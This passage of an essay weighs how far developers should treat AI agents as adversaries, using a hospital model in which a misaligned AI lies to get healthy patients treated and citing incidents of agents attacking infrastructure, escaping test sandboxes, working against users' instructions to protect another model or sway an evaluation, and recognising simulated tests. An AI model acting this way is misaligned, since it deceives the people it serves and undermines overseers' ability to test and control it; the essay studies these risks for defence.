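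Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and knows that 30 of them need a risky treatment, but not which 30. It scores 1 for each patient it treats correctly and −1 for each it treats unnecessarily. Without the AI, it treats nobody and scores 0. If it gives the AI information that singles out a group of 30, an aligned AI might identify exactly the right patients, and the hospital would score 30. A misaligned AI could get 30 healthy people treated, for a score of −30. It can't get the other 70 treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 30 patients do.

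A worst-case planner rejects the AI, because not using it yields 0 and using a misaligned one yields −30. But if the chance of misalignment is 10%, using the AI yields 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 24 on average. Rejecting it is the best choice only when that chance is above one half.

If 40 of the 100 patients need treatment, a misaligned AI has more room to lie. Given information that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60, it can claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do, which gives a score of −60. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the AI only enough information to single out just under 20 patients.

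| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Full information | Limited information | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −4 | 0 |

Full information is best if the chance is below a third, and limited information is best between a third and a half.

These thresholds apply when a mistake does only as much harm as a success does good. In the first example, if an unnecessary treatment did 99 times as much harm as a correct one did good, the hospital should shut the AI out once the chance of misalignment passed 1%. Worst-case reasoning is therefore too cautious for recommending films but may be right for controlling a power grid. The model also assumes that the AI can do harm only through its recommendations, but OpenAI's agents did harm by a route that nobody had meant to give them.

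### Is it too early to plan for an adversary?

Ordinary engineering might have prevented all these incidents, which is a good reason to doubt that developers need to treat current models as adversaries. Anthropic believes that its four cases would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no model breaking out to reach outside resources when it ran recent tests inside its own sandbox tools. OpenAI found that agents became more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Better instructions would rarely deter a human adversary such as a terrorist. Developers who assume hostility may also waste effort looking for a plot when the cause is a broken task.

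A defence has to withstand what an agent does, whatever its reasons. Ozer and colleagues recommend treating agents in cybersecurity tests as hostile because of what they can do and reach, without assuming they have human motives. The motives aren't always innocent either. Anthropic has published case studies in which models worked against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack calls it a major warning shot that might be the last.

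Evidence that newer models behave better has the weakness described at the start of this section. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

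A developer can justify some defences without deciding whether its agents are after a score or have plans of their own. Cutting a test off from the internet hinders the agents in either case, whereas removing impossible tasks helps only if they are after a score.
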